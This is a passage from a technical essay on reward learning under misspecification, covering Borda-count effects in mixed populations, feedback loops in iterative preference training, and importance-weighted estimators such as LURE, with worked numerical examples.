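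In the A/B example, only θ = −3 is exact for B. It predicts −3 for A, an error of 4, while A is only 2 worse than B, so ρ would be 2, well outside the permitted range. Banerjee and Gopalan's problem with rewards of 20 and 18 is also outside the range, with a ρ of about 5.7, although it is robust. The gap condition is sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

### How reward learning differs from a bandit

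The negative theorem for bandits doesn't carry over directly to learning rewards from people, because it relies on the need to avoid poor actions. A bandit learner loses reward whenever it tries poor actions, so it has to stop trying them. A reward learner only uses up questions. It can ask about a terrible policy without putting it into practice, and it is judged on the policy it chooses at the end. With 101 policies and a few hundred questions, it could ask about every policy several times.

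The learner can't query every policy when there are too many. With two actions available in each of 20 states, there are more than a million deterministic policies. The learner has to use its reward class to infer the value of policies it hasn't queried, and if that class is wrong, the inferences can be wrong too. With policy-targeted queries, the learner also saves some queries the way a bandit algorithm does, by no longer querying policies it estimates to be poor.

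*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses the search for the best arm when only the final choice matters and the linear model is wrong. The best arm remains identifiable if a measure of the misspecification is less than half the smallest difference in reward between the best arm and any other. The basic reason is that if every prediction is within half that difference of the truth, the errors can't reverse the order of the best arm and another. In the A/B example, the best compromise is wrong by 2 on each policy and half the difference is 1, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

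### Right, curable and incurable

A wrong reward class leads to the right policy in every robust problem, whatever the learner asks, and in other problems it can still do so because of what the learner asks. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who chooses how hard to work. The tax rate rises with income, but the worker thinks the tax is a straight-line function of income. Suppose income equals effort x, and the tax and the cost of effort are each x²/200. The best effort is then 50. The worker fits a line to tax bills at the income they earn, and this line has the right slope there, so a worker at 50 has no reason to change. The line is badly wrong for much higher and lower incomes, but the worker doesn't need those predictions to stay at the best effort.

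More representative data would make this worker's decision worse. A line fitted to tax bills spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 150 has a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The worker would then choose an effort of 25, and the payoff would fall from 25 to 18.75. Concentrating the data on cases that matter for the decision can therefore make a simple model more useful, which is the best argument for policy-targeted queries under misspecification. This works only if the learner is already near the right decision or the data lead it there.

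In other problems, the learner settles on the wrong policy but would choose the right one with different data. In the A/B example, it would choose B if more than a quarter of the ratings were about B. Importance weighting could have the same effect, provided the learner sometimes asks about B.

Sometimes the only remedy is to ask a different type of question. Suppose A is worth 1 and has a feature of 3, while B is worth 3 and has a feature of 1. If the model predicts θ times the feature, it fits A's rating exactly at θ = 1/3 and B's at θ = 3, so any mix of accurate ratings gives a positive θ and ranks A first. Asking how much better B is than A gives a difference of 2, which the model fits exactly at θ = −1, and a negative θ ranks B first.

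No amount of data can make a reward model rank the best policy first if no reward function in its class does so. Suppose a household values a room at 0 when it is 60°F, 10 at 70°F and 4 at 80°F. A thermostat whose reward model can represent only straight lines in temperature can't rank 70°F first. If it gets ratings for only 60°F and 70°F, the line rises and it chooses 80°F. If it gets ratings for only 70°F and 80°F, the line falls and it chooses 60°F, the worst of the three. An accurate comparison can also lead to the worst choice, because learning that 70°F is better than 80°F makes the line fall too.

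Policy-targeted queries do as well as they can in this problem. The thermostat's only candidate settings are 60°F and 80°F, so the queries cover those two and correctly identify 80°F as the better one. That setting earns a reward of 4, while 70°F would earn 10, but the queries don't cover 70°F because it is never a candidate. Choosing 70°F would require a richer reward class, such as one with a feature for the distance from 70°F.

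## What happens when the model of human answers is wrong

A reward class that gives every option its own reward can represent any ranking, so it avoids the thermostat's problem. The learner can still end up with the wrong policy, because it uses a model of how humans answer to infer rewards from their answers, and those inferences can be wrong if the model is wrong.

Suppose a correct but plain reply is worth 2 to a person, and a mistaken but confident one is worth 1. In a quick comparison, the confident tone adds 1.5 to the mistaken reply's appeal. If the person otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule, they choose the mistaken reply 62 per cent of the time, and the learner gives it the higher reward. Asking about other pairs wouldn't reveal the error, because tone adds the same amount in every comparison, so "reward plus tone" fits all the answers perfectly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited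 Reward Learning*, proves that the fitted reward includes any fixed bonus of this kind.

A learner with a wrong model of human answers can infer the wrong rewards whatever it asks. Sampling bias matters when no possible set of rewards is consistent with people's answers. The fitted rewards are then a compromise between conflicting answers, and the mix of questions determines which answers count most.

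### Choices between gambles

When Sloman and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve, and quadratics to a cubic, the adaptive learner predicted worse than the random one. The adaptive learner's questions did not depend on the answers, because with a linear model and a fixed noise level, the expected information from a measurement depends only on where the earlier measurements were. It therefore asked the same questions however badly the model fitted, so the extra loss in the worse-fitting runs can't have come from worse questions.

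Their next experiment was about preferences, and here the best question did depend on earlier answers. Each question offered a choice between a gamble and nothing. The gamble paid G with probability p and otherwise cost L. The learner assumed expected utility theory, under which the gamble's value is

V = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

and the person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−V)). The learner had to estimate only α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

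The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. It changes the formula by making losses count more than gains (by a factor between 1 and 2 in these simulations) and replacing each probability p with the weight exp(−(−ln p)^γ). If γ is 0.5, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 12 per cent and an even chance gets 43 per cent.

A gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10 shows why no α can fit such a person. Under expected utility, the gain and loss terms cancel, so V is zero and the predicted acceptance rate is 50 per cent for every α. Under prospect theory, with α and γ both 0.5 and a loss factor of 1.5, V is −0.69 and the person accepts 33 per cent of the time.

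Sloman and colleagues generated 200 random gambles. At each of 100 steps, the adaptive learner chose the gamble with the highest expected information gain about α, while the random learner picked one of the 200 at random. They then measured how well each learner predicted the answers to all 200, averaged over 1,000 simulated experiments. When people followed expected utility, both learners came close to the lowest possible loss, the adaptive one faster. The adaptive learner's loss was consistently higher than the random learner's when people followed prospect theory instead. Greater misspecification generally did more harm, though the relationship was weaker than in the regression experiments.

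Whether the response model is wrong or the reward class is too small depends on whether loss aversion reflects what people care about. If people really do care more about losses, the reward class is missing a parameter. If, on reflection, they would reject the extra weight they give losses, the reward class is adequate and the response model is wrong. The answers are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to distinguish the two. Sloman and colleagues also measured only prediction, and did not test whether the adaptive learner would have chosen worse gambles for a person.

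### Assuming noisier answers

The harm was smaller when the learner assumed that the simulated people chose more randomly than they did. Sloman and colleagues had the learner multiply V by 0.1 before predicting a choice, while the simulated people used V itself. For a gamble with a V of 2, this lowers the predicted acceptance rate from 88 to 55 per cent.

In the regression experiments, assuming more noise could have helped by widening the model's predictions or by slightly changing which questions were chosen. To find out which, the researchers gave the noisier model the questions chosen with the less noisy one. The harm fell by almost as much as before, so nearly all the benefit came from the wider predictions. By the researchers' measure, the largest misspecification in any run fell from 4.44 to 1.85. In a further test with yes-or-no answers and an artificial curve, each increase in assumed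 noise reduced the harm without removing it.

The gamble model has no parameter that can freely rescale V, but a flexible reward class could cancel the assumed noise by making every reward ten times as large. With plenty of answers, its predictions and ranking of policies would then be the same as before.

### People who are inconsistent or change their minds

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people who broke the usual assumptions in several ways. Their example is choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. In an earlier study, real people shown the same pair of patients in several sessions departed from their usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time on some pairs. Many also weighted the patients' features differently from session to session.

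The learner assumed a linear reward and asked for up to 50 comparisons. One active method chose comparisons with the BALD rule, and the other chose the comparison nearest its current decision boundary. When the simulated people answered using decision trees, combinations of features, or features hidden from the learner, the advantage of active learning over random questions shrank as the mismatch grew. With severe mismatches, active learning did about as well as random questions, and with decision trees and few features it sometimes did worse.

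The type of noise mattered more than the amount. In one version, the person weighed the options correctly and a random amount was then added to the difference. BALD beat random questions even with a lot of this noise. In the other, the person used slightly different weights for each question, and both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. With the first type of noise, a large enough difference between two patients produces a reliable answer, but with the second, doubling every difference between them also doubles the noise, so the answer is no more reliable.

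Keswani and colleagues also had people change their preferences partway through. With five features, BALD recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither active method did better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes they did worse. The active methods had chosen their earlier questions to refine an estimate of preferences that the person no longer had.

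Active learning also didn't help in a test with real human answers. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no active method beat its own random version on labels from a crowd of annotators, possibly because the labels mixed different people's preferences.

### One reward for several people

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong for the pooled answers even when each person follows it exactly, if people have different rewards and the answers are anonymous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) points out that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not generally a Bradley–Terry model, so there may be no single set of rewards that reproduces the answers, however flexible the class of reward models.

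What the learner fits instead is known exactly. Let D(z) be option z's share of the options shown, with both options in a pair drawn independently, and let P(y ≻ z) be the proportion of answers that favour y over z. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). At the best fit, no small change in y's reward can lower the penalty, which requires

the sum over z of D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the sum over z of D(z) × P(y ≻ z)

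The right-hand side is y's Borda count, its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, where drawing y itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side is the same chance computed from the fitted rewards, and it rises with r(y). An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this proof and trace the equation to work that predates Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version for what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who is answering and, in a dataset where some annotators judged how helpful a reply was and others how harmless, which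 of the two each annotator judged.

If everyone shares one set of rewards and follows the Bradley–Terry rule, the Borda ranking matches the true ranking for every D. In a mixed population, the two rankings may differ, and the Borda ranking can change with D. Even unlimited answers don't remove this dependence, because D describes the questions.

### When narrower sampling helps

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three replies:

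| Reply | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best reply on average is y2. The proportions of answers are

P(y1 ≻ y2) = ½σ(5) + ½σ(−6) = ½(0.9933 + 0.0025) = 0.4979

P(y1 ≻ y3) = ½σ(2) + ½σ(−1) = ½(0.8808 + 0.2689) = 0.5749

P(y2 ≻ y3) = ½σ(−3) + ½σ(5) = ½(0.0474 + 0.9933) = 0.5204

Let y3 have a share s of the options shown, with y1 and y2 splitting the rest equally. Then the Borda counts are

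y1: ½(1 − s)(0.5 + 0.4979) + 0.5749s

y2: ½(1 − s)(0.5 + 0.5021) + 0.5204s

| Share of y3 | Borda count of y1 | Borda count of y2 | Higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.89% | 50.11% | y2 |
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | y2 |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | y1 |
| 33.3% | 52.43% | 50.75% | y1 |

The ranking of y1 and y2 flips when y3's share reaches about 3.7 per cent. The reply y2 narrowly beats y1 in a direct comparison, but y1 does better than y2 against y3, which matters more as y3 becomes more common. A learner that gave the three replies equal shares would wrongly choose y1. It would also rank y3 last, and if it then stopped querying y3, it would eventually switch to y2.

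The switch would be slow. When y1 and y2 are the only options, y2 wins just 50.2 per cent of comparisons, so its lead would take about 225,000 answers to reach two standard errors.

The lead is small because choice rates barely change once a preference is strong. Type B prefers y2 to y1 by 6 units and chooses it 99.8 per cent of the time, so a preference of 12 units could add only 0.2 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues found that if people really did answer more randomly, with every reward difference counting half as much, y2 would win even with equal shares. Choice probabilities would then be further from 0 and 100 per cent and vary more with the strength of a preference.

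### When narrower sampling does harm

In a different population, dropping the weakest option leads to the wrong choice. Suppose 60 per cent of people have rewards of 2 for *a*, 0 for *b* and −3 for *c*, and the other 40 per cent have rewards of 0, 10 and 5. The mean rewards are

a: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

b: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

c: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 5 = 0.2

The best option on average is *b*, and *c* looks like a waste of questions. The proportions of answers are

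P(a ≻ b) = 0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−10) = 0.5285 + 0.0000 = 0.5285

P(a ≻ c) = 0.6σ(5) + 0.4σ(−5) = 0.5960 + 0.0027 = 0.5987

P(b ≻ c) = 0.6σ(3) + 0.4σ(5) = 0.5715 + 0.3973 = 0.9689

With equal shares, the Borda counts are

a: (0.5 + 0.5285 + 0.5987) / 3 = 0.542

b: (0.4715 + 0.5 + 0.9689) / 3 = 0.647

c: (0.4013 + 0.0311 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.311

They add up to 1.5, as they should, since each pair's two chances add up to 1. The learner ranks *b* first, correctly. If *c* has a share s and the other two split the rest equally, *a*'s lead over *b* is

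½(1 − s)(1.0285 − 0.9715) + s(0.5987 − 0.9689) = 0.0285(1 − s) − 0.3702s

This is zero when s is 0.0285/0.3987, or about 7.1 per cent. Below that, *a* wins.

| Share of c | Borda count of a | Borda count of b | Higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 54.2% | 64.7% | b |
| 10% | 52.3% | 53.4% | b |
| 5% | 51.8% | 51.0% | a |
| 0% | 51.4% | 48.6% | a |

In a direct comparison, the majority's mild preference for *a* outweighs the minority's very strong preference for *b*. Comparisons with *c* add information about the minority, because almost everyone ranks *b* above *c* but the minority ranks *a* below *c*. These comparisons therefore help to choose between *a* and *b*, even though *c* has no chance of being the best.

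A learner that aims its questions at the best policy could easily lose this information. Suppose it asks for 100 comparisons of each pair, ranks *b* first and *c* last, and then asks only about *a* and *b*. If answers arrive at their expected rates, the fitted rewards of *a* and *b* become equal at about 650 comparisons of that pair for every 100 of each other pair, so the learner switches its choice from *b* to *a* after about 550 more questions. Every further answer then makes it more confident in *a*, which is a form of lock-in.

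Calling this a mistake assumes that the best option is the one with the highest mean reward. By majority vote, *a* is the right choice because it beats both others in direct comparisons, and equal sampling makes the learner choose wrongly. Shirali and colleagues argue for the mean. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the answers. The mean weights everyone equally, and unequal weights would need a strong justification.

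No choice of comparisons can reliably identify the mean reward if the answers are anonymous. If the minority valued *b* at 100 instead of 10, *b*'s mean reward would be 40 instead of 4, but the share of answers favoring each option would change by at most 0.3 percentage points for any pair. Numerical ratings don't have this limit if people report their rewards on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to such ratings converges to the mean reward.

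### When the mix of options makes no difference

In some mixed populations, the learner's choice of questions cannot reverse the ranking. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition called strong transitivity. It requires that the options can be ordered so that each one beats those below it. For any three options, the top one must also beat the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the bottom one. A higher option then does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent, so no mix of opponents can reverse their order.

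Both examples fail this test. In the first, y2 beats y3 52 per cent of the time, while y1 beats y3 57 per cent of the time. In the second, *a* beats *c* 60 per cent of the time, while *b*, which usually loses to *a*, beats *c* 97 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that without strong transitivity, the choice of D can put the best option in any position except last, even when the preferences have a clear order from best to worst. Such preferences exist for any number of options above two. With ten options, the best could rank anywhere from first to ninth. Their result is for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method of training an assistant directly on comparisons, which also scores each reply by its Borda count.

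Shirali and colleagues found a case in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, treating the four answers as the options. When all four had equal shares, the Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average reward favoured the fourth. Moving a fifth of the total share between answers changed the winner. They picked this question as an illustration, but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

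For a chat assistant, unequal shares can arise without anyone choosing them. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and each wording counts as another option. Suppose the pool in the second example held seven versions of *a*, seven of *b* and one of *c*. Drawing from it at random would give *c* a share of 1 in 15, or 6.7 per cent, and *a* would win even though nobody's preferences had changed.

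Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a mixed population can lose. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely users' choices follow their utilities. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, for the worst possible population. If each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. When β is 5, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is 2.53, so even the best method may achieve only about 40 per cent of the possible average utility.

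Standard RLHF can do much worse. If the trained assistant has to stay close to the model it started from, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit when the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. Active learners also choose the two options together, but Gölz and colleagues assume that the distribution of pairs doesn't change in response to the answers.

### Pair counts and limited attention

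Other recent work finds that the fitted ranking depends, for different reasons, on which pairs people compare. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of Direct Preference Optimization, the cause is that the assistant has only one adjustable parameter. The untrained assistant gives each of the three replies a probability of one third, so no reply is rare, but when one pair dominates the data, the trained assistant earns a lower average reward than the untrained one. They fix how many times each pair is compared in advance, so the questions are not adaptive.

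A flexible reward class would solve that problem, but it doesn't help in Xing's model, where people have limited attention. Everyone agrees on the rewards, but some differences are harder to notice than others. The log-odds of a choice are the reward difference multiplied by an attention factor, which varies from pair to pair. A subtle factual error may make a large difference in reward and still leave the answers close to 50–50, from which a Bradley–Terry learner infers a small difference.

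In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People notice the difference between B and C easily, but the other two differences are harder to see. With one of the settings Xing tested, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A beats C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair. If all pairs are equally common, the Borda counts are

A: (0.5 + 0.599 + 0.599) / 3 = 0.566

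B: (0.5 + 0.401 + 0.881) / 3 = 0.594

B therefore gets the higher fitted reward. If C's share falls below about 26 per cent, with A and B splitting the rest equally, A gets the higher fitted reward instead. Dropping the worst option is better here, as in Shirali and colleagues' example.

Xing's result on rankings also assumes a fixed distribution of questions, but another result in the same paper covers questions chosen in response to earlier answers. The information an answer gives about the reward difference is proportional to the square of the attention factor, so if people are half as attentive, the learner needs about four times as many answers. Choosing questions cleverly can't avoid this. A learner that looks for answers close to 50–50 may do particularly badly, since it will tend to choose pairs whose differences people fail to notice.

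Xing looked for such inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If every model had one underlying score, the log-odds around any loop of models would cancel, apart from chance variation. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds did not cancel, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The votes therefore don't fit any single set of scores, although the misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. Limited attention may not be the cause, because the votes also combine different people and prompts.

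### Sampling from the current policy

Developers often train an assistant in rounds. The current version writes replies, people compare them, and their answers train the next version. Later questions therefore depend on earlier answers, but only because those answers changed the policy that writes the replies. Nobody chooses the questions for the information they would provide.

Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for IPO. In each round, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

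reference probability × exp(k × Borda count)

where k sets the strength of the update. The Borda count is measured against replies from the current policy, sometimes mixed with replies from a fixed source. The reference is a model that the new version has to stay close to, and developers may keep it fixed or move it towards the current policy.

The loop may never settle if preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose each of three replies beats the next 80 per cent of the time, and all the replies come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues' condition implies that the policy oscillates if k is above about 5.8 and the reference is fixed. If the reference is weighted 90 per cent towards the current policy, it oscillates if k is above about 2.5. If the reference is the current policy, it oscillates for any k.

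When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy concentrates on the top reply. If the reference is the current policy, that reply's probability approaches 100 per cent. People prefer this reply, so the ranking stays correct, but the policy's replies become less varied.

To test both effects, Chen and colleagues simulated preferences using real replies and their scores from HelpSteer, a public dataset. They took four replies at a time and compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which gave 118 sets of circular preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive sets. They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on each set. Stronger updates and a reference closer to the current policy produced larger oscillations in the circular sets and more concentrated policies in the transitive ones.

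The population in which *b* has the highest mean reward is neither circular nor strongly transitive. Suppose the loop starts with equal probabilities for *a*, *b* and *c*, with k at 1, unlimited answers in each round, and the current policy as both the reference and the source of replies. After ten rounds, the probability of *b* has risen to about 56 per cent and that of *c* has fallen to about 2 per cent. With so few comparisons against *c*, the majority's mild preference for *a* over *b* begins to dominate. *a* overtakes *b* after a little over 20 rounds and reaches 99 per cent after about 180.

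## Correcting the bias by reweighting the answers

Importance weighting lets a learner sample some kinds of example more heavily than others and still estimate errors correctly, because it gives more weight to the answers the learner was less likely to collect. In the earlier example, a tenth of the photographs show night scenes. If a learner labels every night scene and one in nine day scenes, half its labels go to each. Counting each day label nine times gives error estimates of 8.5 per cent for model A and 11 per cent for model B. These match the true error rates, whereas the unweighted labels made B look better.

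### Asking with a known probability

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learning method on this idea. Cases arrive one at a time. For each case, the learner computes a probability p from the case and the earlier answers, and requests the label with that probability. A labelled case joins the data with a weight of 1/p. After T cases, the estimated loss of a model f is

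L_T(f) = (1/T) × the sum over labelled cases of L(y, f(x)) / p

If a case is queried with probability p and its answer is given weight 1/p, the case counts once on average. For a model fixed in advance, the expected weighted loss therefore equals the population risk, whatever rule sets the probabilities. The learner picks the model with the lowest weighted loss.

The guarantee requires that p never fall below some positive number p_min. For a class of N models with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's estimate is within

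(√2 / p_min) × √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. This margin shrinks to zero as T grows, so the learner converges on the best model in the class, even if every model in the class is wrong. The price depends on p_min, because a single answer can have a weight as high as 1/p_min. In the worst case, the learner needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as random sampling, which is 200 times as many if p_min is 0.1.

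If p is zero for some group of cases, there are no answers from that group to reweight. This happens in Dasgupta's four-group example, where the learner never queries the near-left group. Suppose it instead queried every centre point and a tenth of all other points. Out of 1,000 points, it would request about 145 labels. About five would come from the near-left group, and each would count ten times. The learner's old threshold would then have about 50 weighted mistakes and the better threshold about 25. But the estimate is noisy. There is about an 11 per cent chance that the old threshold would still look better because fewer than three near-left points got labels. With 10,000 points, that chance is negligible.

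Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose a rule for setting p. The learner keeps every model whose weighted loss is close to the lowest, and sets p to the largest possible difference between any two of these models' losses on the new case. If that difference is 0.05, the learner requests the label 5 per cent of the time. Under this rule p can safely fall to zero, because a case on which all the remaining models have the same loss can't help to choose between them.

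With this rule, a linear classifier used less than a third of 2,000 labels to learn to tell handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as one trained on all of them. A simpler version based on ten decision trees, with p_min at 0.1, requested between 40 and 82 per cent of the labels on five standard datasets. Compared with training on every label, its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher.

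### Drawing from a pool

Plain importance weights fail when a learner chooses from a fixed pool without repeating a case, as most active learners do. If the pool has N cases and the learner picked its m-th case with probability q_m, the plain weight is 1/(N × q_m). The first draw can land on any case, so its weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss. Each later draw can't land on the cases already picked, so its weighted loss leaves them out. If a learner labelled a whole pool of 100 in random order, the plain weights would fall from 1 to 0.01, and the estimated loss would be about half the true loss.

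Farquhar and colleagues developed two corrections. The first, PURE (plain unbiased risk estimator), adds the losses of all earlier cases back into each term. This removes the bias but favours cases drawn early. In the pool of 100, the first case would have a weight of 1.99 and the last a weight of 0.01. The second, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), combines the same terms in proportions that give every draw an expected weight of 1. The estimated risk is the average of v_m × L_m over the M labelled cases, where L_m is the loss on the m-th case and

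v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

At the m-th draw, N − m + 1 cases are left, so a purely random draw picks each with probability q_m = 1/(N − m + 1) and has a weight of 1. Every weight is also 1 if the learner labels the whole pool.

For a pool of 100 and a budget of 10 labels, a random first draw would pick each case with probability 0.01. If the learner picked its first case with probability 0.05, the weight is

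1 + 90/99 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.27

If it picked a case that had a probability of only 0.002, the weight is

1 + 90/99 × (5 − 1) = 4.6

The unlikely case counts 17 times as much as the likely one.

LURE also needs every unlabelled case to have some chance of selection. If the learner always ignores a group, the estimate is too low by the total loss on that group divided by N. Most acquisition functions don't meet this condition, since the learner takes the highest-scoring question. IDRL does this too, so LURE can't reweight its answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either choosing a question at random a small fraction of the time or turning the scores into selection probabilities that rise with the score.

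### Weighting the A/B example

Suppose a learner that favours A asks a random question 10 per cent of the time and otherwise asks about A. B then gets 5 per cent of the ratings. The unweighted fit is θ = 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, so the learner still favours A.

To give the two policies equal shares, we weight each rating of A by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 and each rating of B by 0.5/0.05 = 10. The fit then becomes θ = −1, which ranks B first.

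| | Average squared error, unweighted | Average squared error, weighted to equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 (prefers A) | 0.76 | 7.24 |
| θ = −1 (prefers B) | 4 | 4 |

The weighted fit also stays the same when the learner's behaviour changes. Once the learner favours B, ratings of A become the rare ones and count 10 times each, but θ is still −1. The learner can therefore no longer settle on following A.

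The cost is more noise. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 ratings, this is

1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The estimate is as noisy as one from 190 evenly divided ratings, about 19 per cent of the number the learner collected. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of θ is about 0.07, which is too small to put the ranking in doubt. Collecting fewer ratings is riskier. With only 40, there is a 13 per cent chance that none is about B, in which case no weighting can help.

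Exploring less makes the weights more extreme. If the ε-greedy rule described earlier favoured A throughout, it would collect only about 100 ratings of B in 10,000 rounds. Reweighting all 10,000 ratings to equal shares would also give θ = −1, but they would be only as informative as about 300 balanced ratings.

Reweighting affects a wrong model by changing which answers it fits most closely. Adding the missing constant term corrects the model, and the fit is then the same under any weights. Reweighting also can't help in the problems where every mix of ratings leads to the wrong policy, or where no model in the reward class ranks the best policy first.

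### Straight lines and neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues tested both estimators as training objectives. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. The pool had 101 points, five of them in a small cluster far from the rest. The learner tended to pick points far from those it had already labelled, so it over-represented the cluster, which pulled the unweighted line towards those points. The weighted line was close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. Over 1,000 runs, its test loss was nearly optimal even with few labels, although the weighted estimates of loss were noisier than the unweighted ones.

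Reweighting did not help neural networks. The main test used a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To make the sampling bias more damaging, Farquhar and colleagues used a pool with 100 times as many zeros as nines and gave a tenth of the images random labels. The learner started with ten labelled images and added one at a time, drawing each with a probability based on its BALD score. LURE removed the bias from the estimated loss and reduced the estimate's variance, but networks trained with it had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained on the plain average. Weighting gave the same or slightly worse results in three variations, which used pictures of clothing, a balanced set of digits and a different type of Bayesian neural network.

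They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Overfitting makes the loss on the training data look too low, while active learning usually makes it look too high because the learner picks difficult cases. In the digit experiment the two were of similar size, so correcting the sampling bias left nothing to offset the overfitting. For the straight line, overfitting was small and sampling bias was nearly the whole problem. For the clothing pictures, overfitting was so much larger that correcting the sampling bias hardly mattered.

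Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network averages the predictions from its different layers, and can rely on the shallower, simpler ones while data are scarce. It should therefore overfit less and, by the cancellation argument, benefit from weighting. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions for most of them, these networks overfit less than a common alternative. LURE removed the sampling bias, but test performance hardly changed.

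Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add as much variance as they remove bias. They also object to the idea that sampling bias and overfitting bias cancel, arguing that overfitting appears as variance between training runs, which adds to the error whatever the bias. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because they describe the sampling bias in these networks as larger than the overfitting bias in one part of the paper and smaller in another.

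The A/B example suggests a simpler reason, which is compatible with both accounts. A straight line can't fit every point, so the weights determine where its errors fall. A large network can fit nearly all its training points at once, like the A/B model with the constant term, so the weights have little effect. If so, weighting should also make less difference to large reward models than to linear ones. Anonymous answers from people with different rewards are an exception, because even a flexible reward class may not be able to fit them all.

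### Weights in testing

Weighting has worked better for testing finished models, where overfitting isn't a concern. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used LURE to estimate the loss of Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on text-classification tasks. A second model, sometimes much smaller, predicted where the tested model's loss would be high, and the procedure sampled those cases more often. With up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32 per cent lower than with randomly chosen test cases.

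This is possible because well-chosen sampling probabilities reduce variance as well as removing bias. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the probability of drawing each case is proportional to its loss, the LURE estimate has no error for any number of labels. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but even a rough prediction of them helps.

The method failed in one setting, when the 70-billion-parameter model chose the film reviews for its own test. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75 per cent were mislabelled. Removing the high-loss reviews from the pool solved the problem. A strong model is confident about such reviews and so rarely draws them, but when it did, a large weight probably multiplied a large loss. Human preference data have the same weakness, because a careless mistake on a question with a weight of 10 counts ten times.

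Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the variance further by using predicted labels for the whole pool. For each case drawn, they subtract the loss that the predicted label would give and add the average of these predicted losses over the pool, which leaves the expected value unchanged. If the correction has a correlation of 0.8 with the original estimate, scaling it optimally cuts the variance by 64 per cent. They also mix a small uniform probability into every draw, because their bound on the variance is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of drawing any case.

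### Choosing the target distribution

Weights correct a sample towards a target distribution, which someone has to choose. Beygelzimer and colleagues use the stream of incoming cases, and Farquhar and colleagues use the pool. Using the pool makes sense for scans or photographs, where it resembles the cases the model will later be used on. But a pool of robot clips or chatbot replies often reflects only how somebody generated it. If the pool in the A/B example held nine slightly different versions of A for every version of B, weighting to the pool would give B 10 per cent of the weight. The fit would be θ = 0.6, and the learner would choose A. The guarantee would still hold, because θ = 0.6 is the best fit to that pool.

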